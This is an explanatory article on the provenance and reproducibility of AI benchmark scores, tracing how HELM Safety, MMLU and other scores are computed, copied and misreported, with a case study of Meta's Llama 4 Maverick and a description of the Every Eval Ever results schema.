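# Provenance and Reproducibility of AI Safety Benchmark Data

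## What has to be recorded behind a benchmark number

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare models. A safety benchmark tests for harmful behavior, such as explaining how to make a weapon, endorsing a stereotype or drafting a fraudulent email. Benchmarks are also used outside research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that rely on them, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

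A score in a policy report has usually been copied several times since the test was run. Its provenance is the record of who produced it, from what inputs, by what steps, and where they published it. Keeping that record is mostly dull clerical work, and the field has done it poorly. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results.

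### How single answers become a score

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a typical case, is a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that combines five existing benchmarks. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias. SimpleSafetyTests is a list of 100 bluntly harmful requests. HarmBench covers harmful requests ranging from cybercrime to chemical weapons. AnthropicRedTeam collects conversations in which testers tried to provoke bad behaviour. XSTest mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound alarming.

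An evaluation harness is the software that gives test items to a model and scores its answers. Tests in which a model has to act, say by browsing or running code, also use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act in several steps. On BBQ, the harness checks the model's choice against the right one. On the other four benchmarks, two more language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge the replies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the leaderboard, reports that each judge grades the reply on a five-point rubric and the harness averages the two grades. The HarmBench score is the average over all HarmBench items, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the HELM Safety score is the average of the five benchmark scores. Both are aggregates, single numbers that summarise many items, tests or runs. They are calculated from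 instance-level data, which consist of each test item, the model's answer and the score for that answer.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on the share of items that had one of two possible outcomes, such as passing rather than failing.

A HarmBench score has to be recorded with its judge and prompting method, because both affect the result. When Kaiyom and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge one weak model's HarmBench replies, it graded only 72.8 percent of them, largely because it refused to handle the harmful text. GPT-4o graded them all. When the same team added machine-made adversarial text to the HarmBench prompts, scores fell by 25.9 percent on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.633 to 0.281.

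### The travels of one number

In autumn 2025, version 1.16.0 of the leaderboard gave xAI's Grok 4 a mean score of 0.84. The Future of Life Institute copied the mean and its five component scores into *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025): 0.40 on HarmBench, 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.94 on BBQ, 0.96 on AnthropicRedTeam and 0.97 on XSTest. These average 0.838, which rounds to the reported mean, but nobody could check this if only the mean had been recorded.

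Averaging the results of a test run loses information. A HarmBench score of 0.40 could come from full marks on two replies in five and zero on the rest, or from middling marks throughout. Those two models would behave very differently in use, and only the instance-level data can distinguish them. The HELM harness, which CRFM describes in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, does well here because it includes a viewer for individual prompts and responses.

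The next item to record is the paper. Most people citing HELM Safety would cite the 2024 write-up by Kaiyom and colleagues, which covers version 1.0 and 24 models, none of them Grok 4. It lists 321 HarmBench prompts, but by version 1.17.0 there were 400. To find out how many Grok 4 was given in version 1.16.0, a reader has to check that release's files. Anyone who relies on the write-up may well get the number wrong.

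The leaderboard is a web page that changes with each release, as new models and sometimes new items are added. A score recorded without a version number therefore lacks the context needed to interpret it, even if it is copied correctly.

Other researchers then build secondary datasets from published results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* takes 32,400 replies from HELM version 1.17.0, 400 items for each of 81 models, and displays each as correct or incorrect. The judges graded on a finer scale, so somebody chose a cut-off. Applying a cut-off is a transformation, a step that turns one published value into another, as are rescaling, rounding and curve fitting. Stewart and colleagues started from the same release and state their rule, which passes a reply only if both judges gave it full marks. Two of the 400 items dropped out under that rule. Stanford AIMS Lab also warns that the original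 HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to its requests and uses a different judge, whereas HELM sends each request directly. Pooling the two sets of results under one name would mix different tests.

Secondary datasets can also obscure who ran the tests. A result is first-party if the model's developer reported it and third-party if anyone else did, as with HELM's results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting benchmark results, uses a collection of scores in which roughly four in five came from the developers' own materials. A table can include first-party scores, but it needs a column that marks each score as first-party or third-party.

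Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual policy report from the university's institute for human-centred AI, has a bar chart of mean HELM Safety scores on page 166, with Grok 4 at 0.84. The credit line reads "HELM, 2026" and the link leads to the latest version, so neither identifies the version used. The chart includes a GPT-5.1 model dated 13 November 2025, so its data cannot come from version 1.16.0, which CRFM released on 2 October.

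The chart also leaves out the five benchmark scores behind each mean, and this is the most serious omission. Stanford HAI reads the chart as a sign that leading models are converging near the top of the scale. That is a fair reading of the means, since in version 1.16.0 GPT-5 had 0.98 and Grok 4 had 0.84. On HarmBench, however, they had 0.98 and 0.40. Nearly every model does well on the other four benchmarks, so averaging them in shrinks a gap of 0.58 to 0.14. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, lists HELM Safety among its indicators of current harms, so the mean becomes part of another aggregate.

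### Locators and snapshots

A source locator is a pointer precise enough to find the number again. The title of a paper is a weak one. For Grok 4's 0.84 the difference looks like this:

| Part of the locator | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Document | *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom and colleagues | Score table by the Future of Life Institute, copied from the HELM Safety leaderboard |
| Version | none | 1.16.0, released 2 October 2025 |
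| Row and column | none | "Average score", "Grok-4" |
| Date of access | none | Leaderboard read on 3 November 2025 |
| Snapshot | none | Saved copy of the page, with its hash |

A strong source record names both the copy that the reader saw and the original, because copying can introduce errors. A snapshot, which is a copy of a source saved on a given date, preserves the content in case the page later changes or disappears. A data file, where one exists, is a better source to record than a web page. Stanford CRFM (2025) keeps the result files for version 1.7.0 in a public folder, including harm_bench.json, dated 19 May 2025.

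### How a hash identifies a file

Two people can check whether their copies of a file are the same by comparing the copies' cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of practically any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The US standards agency NIST specifies the most common family of these functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). One of them, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest, which people usually write as 64 characters.

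SHA-256 pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. It starts with eight fixed numbers and mixes each block into them in turn, using a long series of shifts, additions and other simple bit operations. The final eight numbers are the digest. Nothing in the procedure is secret or random, so the same bytes give the same digest on any computer. Any change to the file is so likely to change the digest that the exceptions can be ignored in practice. For example, the word "hello", stored as five bytes, has a digest that begins 2cf24dba. With a line break added after the word, the digest begins 5891b5b5.

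An input hash is a digest of a file used in a calculation. It identifies the file's exact bytes but does not show that the data are correct. It is useful only if the digest is stored where the file's owner cannot change it unnoticed. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a paper introducing a language-model benchmark, includes in its text the SHA-256 digest of a checksum manifest, which identifies the exact contents of the whole data package.

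As the "hello" example also shows, two files that hold the same data can have completely different digests if their bytes differ. One program may use Windows line endings and another Unix ones, one may sort models by name and another by score, and a spreadsheet may add the time of saving. The solution is for everyone to convert the data to a fixed file format, often called a canonical form, before hashing it. The format specifies one text encoding, one order for rows and fields, one way of writing numbers, one kind of line ending, and no timestamps. Conversion must not change the meaning of the data. Rounding to two decimals, for example, would make 0.838 and 0.84 the same value. It is safer to keep two digests, one of the snapshot exactly as it arrived and one of the canonical version.

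PROV, a standard vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, describes the history that connects such files. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic terms. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. For example, the five benchmark scores of Grok 4 are entities, averaging them is an activity, the resulting 0.84 is a new entity, and CRFM is an agent. Each version of a web page is a separate entity, so a link to the latest version doesn't record which version was used. A PROV record is still somebody's account of events, as the documentation of the software library prov points out, and accounts can conflict. Stanford AIMS Lab, for instance, attributes HELM's HarmBench grades to HELM's "own safety classifier",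 while Stewart and colleagues attribute them to two general-purpose language models.

### Recomputing, rerunning, replicating

People call a result reproducible in three different senses, and a benchmark can easily satisfy one and fail another.

The most modest form of reproducibility is repeating the calculation from the same data. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, meets this standard because anyone who runs the public scorer on the released outputs gets exactly the published scores. However, the repeated calculation has the same gaps in its data as the original. The release lacks 232 outputs, which is only 1.15 percent of the total, but 77 of them are from the 270 workplace-chat replies that a single model should have had.

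Repeating the test run means asking the models again. *SlopBench* acknowledges that its run cannot be repeated exactly because the release has no run manifest (a file of settings, dates and software versions) and no fixed software environment. *The Metanym Game* deliberately separates recomputing its figures from rerunning the test. One command recomputes every figure from stored records in about a minute. The package excludes fresh runs because models do not answer the same way twice, and the paper separately reports how much changed across three independent runs.

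Rerunning a version of a HELM leaderboard requires the configuration files for that version, as Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* explains. Those files may not stay sufficient. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that the online services it depends on may change and that companies may withdraw models. Once xAI retires Grok 4, nobody outside the company will be able to rerun the test behind the 0.84, though the score can still be recomputed as long as the files survive.

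Replicating the finding is the most demanding, because it requires new items of the same kind and a check on whether the conclusion still holds. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones posted later. Recomputing the score on the old problems would have confirmed it, and rerunning the model on them very probably would have too, so new problems were needed to show that the model had most likely memorised the answers.

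### Claim boundaries

The last thing to record is a claim boundary, an explicit statement of which conclusions a result supports and which it does not. For example, a result can support the claim "On HELM Safety version 1.16.0, Grok 4 had a mean score of 0.84 across five benchmarks" without supporting "Grok 4 behaves safely 84 percent of the time." The mean combines multiple-choice accuracy with judges' grades, so it is not a percentage of anything. The prompts are also a chosen set, with no claim to match what users ask. Kaiyom and colleagues themselves wrote that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe because it does not cover all risks.

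A model may score higher on HarmBench without refusing dangerous requests more often. In the same release, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and Grok 4 scored 0.40, but the copyright items, which make up a quarter of the test, could account for the whole gap. Success on those items probably depends more on what a model has memorised than on its willingness to refuse. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 models passed which items. They held back a fifth of the responses and fitted statistical models to the rest. Separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted the missing responses clearly better than the best single scale did, with an error measure of 0.258 against 0.322.

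Benchmark makers could spare readers some of this work by stating what their benchmarks leave out. Yu and colleagues found such a statement for 72 of the 210 benchmarks they examined. Anyone who quotes a score from the other 138 has to work out what the benchmark doesn't cover.

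## One model name, one benchmark name, several scores: LLaMA 65B and Llama 4 Maverick

Two people can follow accurate source locators and still find scores about 15 points apart for the same model on the same benchmark. This happened in 2023 with LLaMA 65B, the largest of a family of language models that Meta released that February. The benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model answered 63.4 percent of them correctly. Its score was 48.8 percent on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face. People noticed the difference because LLaMA was at the top of that ranking at the time.

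The investigation that followed, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, compared three programs that all run MMLU. One was the original code by the Berkeley team that made the benchmark, which Meta's researchers had adapted for their paper. Another was HELM, the Stanford harness. The leaderboard itself used the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Hugging Face put eight models through all three. Six of them are enough to show the pattern (scores in percent):

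| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B leads in the first two columns but trails Falcon 40B in the last. No fixed correction would turn one column into another. EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower than HELM did, but scored GPT-NeoX 20B almost 8 points higher. GPT-NeoX 20B barely beat random guessing (25 percent) on the other two programs.

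The Hugging Face post that cleared this up has a small provenance error. It calls 63.7 the published number and says it came from the original code, but its own table lists 63.7 under HELM and 63.6 under the original code, and the paper has 63.4. The post also reports a "30% difference", which is correct only as a ratio, because 63.7 is about 30 percent more than 48.8 but 14.9 percentage points higher. The model listed as LLaMA 30B in the table is the one Touvron and colleagues call LLaMA 33B.

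### How three programs marked the same question

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow a given text, the prompt. An evaluation harness has to turn those probabilities into an answer it can mark right or wrong, and the three programs did this differently.

Their prompts were nearly the same. The original code began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a named subject, then gave the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". HELM added the label "Question:" and a stray space. EleutherAI's harness left out the opening line and put the label "Choices:" above the options. All three showed the model five solved examples first, though the order of the examples may have differed.

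They differed more in what they accepted as an answer. The original code picks the most probable of the four letters A, B, C and D. HELM takes the model's most probable next token from the whole vocabulary, and that token has to be the right letter. EleutherAI's harness, in the version from January 2023, compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. It scored each answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. An evaluator could also divide that sum by the number of tokens, so that long answers were not penalized for their length.

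One item that Hugging Face prints is about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct option is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4. Option B is that glucose enters only when insulin is present. Suppose a model gives the probabilities below, which are invented for illustration, and its most probable next token is "Glucose", at 0.30, because it is starting to answer in a full sentence.

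| Option | Letter | Rest of the answer, given the letter | Complete answer | Tokens | Logarithm per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 12 | −0.23 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 9 | −0.29 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 8 | −0.46 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 12 | −0.43 |

The model's knowledge of muscle cells is the same in all four cases, but its answer is correct under two scoring methods and wrong under the other two. It is correct under the original method because A is the most probable of the four letters. It is wrong under HELM's method because "Glucose" is more probable than A. It is also wrong when the harness compares complete answers, since B's 0.072 is higher than A's 0.060. If the evaluator then divides by length, A scores highest and the model is correct.

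Stray words like "Glucose" can't have mattered much for LLaMA 65B. HELM penalises them and the original code ignores them, yet the two scores differ by only 0.1 points, probably because the five solved examples had led the model to reply with a letter. Most of the 15-point gap therefore seems to come from comparing complete answers, but Hugging Face's experiment doesn't isolate the exact share, because the prompt changed along with the scoring. A bug may also have contributed. A participant in the leaderboard's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, and estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. The thread gives 441e6ac as the leaderboard's code revision, while Hugging Face lists e47e01b for its own comparison.

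A careful reader probably could not have worked out the method from the paper, and Hugging Face had to ask the LLaMA team. On MMLU, Touvron and colleagues mention the five examples and where they came from. Their general account of multiple-choice scoring cites EleutherAI's harness and describes picking the most probable "completion", adjusted for length, which could mean either a single letter or a complete answer.

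EleutherAI's volunteers soon rewrote their MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. After that, anyone citing LLaMA 65B's MMLU score from the Open LLM Leaderboard had to give a date to identify which score they meant.

### Settings, scaffolds and providers

Better harnesses have not solved the problem. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model tests, goes through the choices behind a score. The main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Four popular test libraries word the prompt differently and use different default temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The default is 0.0 in EleutherAI's harness (for models reached over the internet), 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1.0 in the code OpenAI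 published with its open model gpt-oss.

When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. Epoch AI found the differences statistically insignificant and saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. With 198 questions and a score near 77 percent, the standard error of a single run is about 3 points. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article on the news site The Decoder, nevertheless describes the range as depending on configuration. Epoch AI adds that developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs, so for current models on a simple multiple-choice test, the choice of library seems to matter far less than it did in 2023.

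Scaffolds matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, a retired benchmark of 500 programming problems, switching the scaffold changed the result by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI writes these as percentages, but The Decoder describes its chart as running from roughly 55 to 72 percent across three scaffolds, so they must be percentage points. The set of problems can change too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble.

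An open model's score can also depend on whose computers it ran on. Many companies rent out access to the same downloadable model through an API, an interface for other people's software. Epoch AI tested five such models on GPQA Diamond through a range of providers, holding everything else constant and averaging four runs. The models were GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Instruct versions of Qwen3 235B and Kimi K2. All five scored differently depending on the provider. In The Decoder's account of the charts, GLM-4.6 had the most striking spread, from around 80 percent with Together and Fireworks to below 40 percent with Mancer and AtlasCloud.

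These differences are weak evidence of what the models can do. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated replies, and some cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock never received the reasoning-effort setting for GPT-OSS, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong. That is a reasonable way to test providers, but Epoch AI doesn't normally use it for the model scores it publishes. GLM-4.6's lowest score mostly reflects a provider's outages, so it would be misleading in a table of model abilities.

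The route to the provider can also affect results. Fireworks did well through its own API but returned empty or truncated replies through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, through its own API format than through the standard one that OpenAI popularised.

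The rule for reading a model's answers, which had caused trouble in 2023, still affected scores in 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, at first did not accept "The best answer is A" as a valid reply to some multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), when the company began accepting it, Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on its overall index, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick gained one point.

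Scores also depend on how many times a model answers each problem. LLaMA 65B solved 50.9 percent of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, when it answered each one once. When Touvron and colleagues drew 100 answers per problem and took the most common one, it solved 69.7 percent. They labelled the two columns clearly. Later practice has been less consistent. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI cut the number of votes per problem on the AIME mathematics test from 64 to 8 between its o1 and o3 models, and Anthropic has switched back and forth between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA. Anthropic's change is less serious, because averaging more trials makes a score steadier without pushing it up, whereas voting usually raises it.

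### Comparison tables with mixed sources

When a company announces a model, it usually prints a table comparing its own results with rivals' scores, which often come from elsewhere. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) states that on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, the company ran its own two models and took the other scores from a public leaderboard. For SWE-Bench Pro, it tested its own models with an internal version of its Antigravity harness, which outsiders presumably can't obtain. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* states that for each competitor, Meta reports the higher of the competitor's own figure and Meta's attempt to reproduce it. This is generous to rivals, but it means that neighbouring cells in one row can come from different procedures.

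By September 2026, published scores for the same model on the same benchmark could differ widely. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published within a week of each other. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4 percent in the Anthropic and Google tables and 68.3 percent in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9 percent in Anthropic's table and 50.3 percent in Meta's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had AutomationBench scores of 19.6 and 46.7 percent, and the higher score was again Meta's. Marie suspects differences in benchmark revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but the published information doesn't show which.

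Anthropic and Google both report 75.4 on OSWorld 2.0, from a single measurement. Google states in its methodology that it took the score directly from Anthropic's announcement, so the two reports together carry no more weight than one against the third company's score. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is named and the procedure really is the same, and that seems right. The problem arises when a company runs its new model again with carefully tuned settings but uses old results for its competitors.

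### Which Maverick?

In all of these cases the evaluators meant to test the same model, but with Llama 4 Maverick, two different models had almost the same name.

Meta released Maverick for download on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put Maverick in second place. LMArena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and it converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd as of 12 April, according to The Decoder.

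The gap of thirty places probably exaggerates the difference between the two versions, since neighbouring models on LMArena often have nearly equal scores. Style fairly clearly accounts for some of the experimental version's success with voters. LMArena published the users' questions, the replies and the votes from more than 2,000 of that version's contests, and the model's answers are long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena's setting that adjusts for length and formatting is switched on, the experimental version drops from second to fifth. The instance-level data revealed this style, which could not be seen from the rating of 1417.

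It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that customised models were not specifically forbidden. The entry's full name was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. LMArena changed its policies as a result.

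Meta's denial, often cited in response to this episode, was about a separate accusation that the company had trained the models on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that," as quoted by The Decoder. Al-Dahle attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not yet set the models up properly. This is plausible, since Epoch AI later found that providers serve new models less well than established ones. The downloadable Maverick may even have received fewer votes because of early faults, but these can't explain why Meta advertised a score from a different model.

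Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made a broader accusation in an interview with the *Financial Times* around the time he left to found a startup. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was well placed to know, but the same interview was also hostile to Meta's new AI leadership. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) reports that LeCun dismissed Alexandr Wang, the company's new AI chief, in those terms.

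Kahn (2026) writes in the *Fortune* article *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas. Kahn does not say where or when Meta did so, or which benchmarks were affected. Meta's own announcement documents the practice only for LMArena. For the other Llama 4 results, the only evidence is LeCun's statement and Kahn's report, which are reason to distrust the scores but do not show which ones are wrong.

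### The fields that were missing

Reporting a few extra fields with each score would have exposed these discrepancies. A shared schema such as Every Eval Ever standardizes such fields.

| Discrepancy | Fields that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B on MMLU: 63.4 or 48.8 | Harness and code revision; full prompt, with the solved examples in order; what counts as an answer; scoring rule, including any adjustment for length |
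| gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond: 74 to 80 | Prompt and temperature; number of questions and runs; standard error |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified: up to 11 and 15 points | Scaffold and its version; tools; number of problems attempted |
| GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond: about 80 or below 40 | API provider and route; limit on answer length; number of failed requests and how they were scored |
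| Llama 4 Scout on Artificial Analysis's index: 36 or 43 | Accepted answer formats; date of the scoring rules |
| LLaMA 65B on GSM8k: 50.9 or 69.7 | Answers drawn per problem; whether the score is an average or a vote |
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0: 75.4 or 68.3 | Who ran the test; where a copied score came from; benchmark revision; harness |
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena: 2nd or 32nd | Exact model identifier; whether the public can get that model; date of the ranking |

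Evaluators already have most of this information when they run a test, so recording it takes little effort. Epoch AI publishes the task definitions for several of its benchmarks and says it uses each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). It says it still plans to link each run to an exact code revision. Recording "default temperature" is also less useful than recording the number, because a company could change the default later.

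The model identifier is the hardest field to get right. Meta's identifier included the word "Experimental", but that didn't tell readers that the downloadable Maverick was a different model. For a model that anyone can download, an evaluator can record an input hash of the weight files (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would distinguish two Mavericks whatever Meta called them. Outsiders can't do this for a model they reach only through a company's API. They can record only the name they requested, the provider and the date, and they have to trust that the company hasn't changed the model behind that name.

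## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: a common record for published scores

Every Eval Ever is a common format for evaluation results and a public database of results in that format. The format has fields for most of the details that would have explained those mismatched scores. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers at universities, companies and non-profits, launched the project in February 2026. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that by May the database held about 230,000 results, which had arrived in 31 different formats. They estimate that rerunning all the tests would cost about $220,000 with a mid-priced model and $370,000 with an expensive one. The estimate assumes 1,000 short questions per test and ignores the extra cost of agents, so the actual cost would be much higher. This expense is a good reason to reuse old scores, if people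 can tell what the scores mean.

The volunteers who fill the database mostly convert existing results. Three programs translate logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness, and the UK AI Security Institute's harness, Inspect. Others copy scores from particular leaderboards.

### A safety score as a record

A record is a JSON file, which is plain text arranged as named fields, and it covers one run of one model. Grok 4's HarmBench score of 0.40, from version 1.16.0 of the HELM Safety leaderboard, can serve as an example. If a volunteer had copied it from the leaderboard on 1 June 2026, the record would look roughly like this:

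```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "helm_safety/xai_grok-4/1780272000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780272000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_name": "HELM Safety v1.16.0",
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Stanford CRFM",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "helm", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": {
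    "name": "Grok-4",
    "id": "xai/grok-4",
    "developer": "xAI",
    "inference_platform": "unknown"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [
    {
      "evaluation_name": "HarmBench",
      "source_data": {
        "dataset_name": "HarmBench",
        "source_type": "url",
        "url": ["address of the leaderboard's result file"]
      },
      "metric_config": {
        "evaluation_description": "Mean grade from two judges, 1 is safest",
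        "min_score": 0.0,
        "max_score": 1.0,
        "score_type": "continuous",
        "lower_is_better": false
      },
      "score_details": { "score": 0.40 }
    }
  ]
}
```

The source_metadata block records where a score came from. Its source_type is "documentation" if a contributor copied the score from a paper or leaderboard, and "evaluation_run" if the score comes from the log of a test that somebody ran locally. The evaluator_relationship field marks the result as first-party or third-party. If xAI had published its own score and a volunteer had copied it, the values would be "documentation" and "first_party".

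The block can name only one source organisation. Someone who took the 0.40 from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the table would have to choose which organisation to name and put the other in a free-text field. The retrieved_timestamp is when the contributor made the record, while the optional evaluation_timestamp is when the test took place, which leaderboards often don't give.

The model block, model_info, records the model's name and how the tester accessed it. For a test through a company's API, inference_platform names the company. For a test on the contributor's own machines, inference_engine gives the software and its version. These fields would have distinguished the many providers' versions of GLM-4.6. Model names are still inconsistent, however. Batzner and colleagues count 22,235 models in the database, but their list of the most-tested ones has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet"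 and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so the figure counts different spellings of a name as separate models.

Generation settings go in a block called generation_config, which holds the temperature, the limit on answer length and, for agents, the tools and other limits. The example lacks this block because the contributor copied only the score. The choice of scaffold can affect scores even more than it did on SWE-bench Verified. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2 percent with CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1 percent compared with 42.2 percent with Claude Code.

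Each entry in evaluation_results records a score, its range, whether higher is better and, if known, the standard error. It can also record the judge model and its instructions, which readers need to interpret a HarmBench score. But the format has no way to mark a score as an average. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the format from July 2026, includes a complaint that HELM's "Mean win rate" looks exactly like a benchmark result. Readers could likewise mistake Grok 4's HELM Safety mean of 0.84 for the result of a sixth test, alongside its HarmBench score of 0.40.

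Instance-level data are optional and go in a companion file with one line per test item. Each line has the prompt, the model's answer, the score and a hash of the item's content. For conversations and agent runs, the line has the whole transcript, including tool use. The main record can include the companion file's name, number of rows and checksum.

### Accepting incomplete records

Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory because a stricter format would have shut out most existing results. The cost is that many records lack the very details that the format was meant to capture:

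| Field | Share of rows with the field filled in, averaged over 31 formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of test items | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Limit on answer length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |

These averages make the database look more complete than it is because they give each format equal weight, regardless of how many rows it supplied. If one source sends 99 rows without a platform and another sends a single row with one, the average over sources is 50 percent, but only 1 percent of the rows have a platform. In the real database, the platform is missing or "unknown" in almost 99 percent of rows. About 71 percent of the rows came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so this one source can largely determine any percentage calculated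 over all rows.

Every run gets a random identifier, called a UUID, rather than a fingerprint calculated from its settings. When most settings are unknown, a fingerprint would give the same identifier to runs that differ only in an unrecorded detail. Even runs with identical settings can produce different results. With random identifiers, both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores stay in the database, and users can see from the records that the scores came from different harnesses.

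The disadvantage is that copied scores look like new measurements. Anthropic's and Google's identical OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 5 would become two records of one measurement. The project's checking program warns about likely duplicates but accepts them, so whoever analyses the data has to remove them. Making the identifiers unique also took some work. According to the EvalEval Coalition, two different tests, arc_easy and arc_challenge, at one point produced files with the same name.

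### Corrections without deletion

Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may change its contents. Otherwise, a researcher who used a record in an analysis might later find a different number under the same identifier. To correct a small error, such as a typo in a model's name, the contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a superseded_by field pointing to it. If the score was faulty, the maintainers keep the record but mark it as retracted and give a short reason. When the format changes, old records remain valid under the version they were written for.

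Wrong numbers therefore stay in the database permanently, and anyone who downloads it without filtering out superseded and retracted records will use them. Despite the promise that records never change, if the maintainers write a retraction notice into the old file, its hash changes even though the score stays the same.

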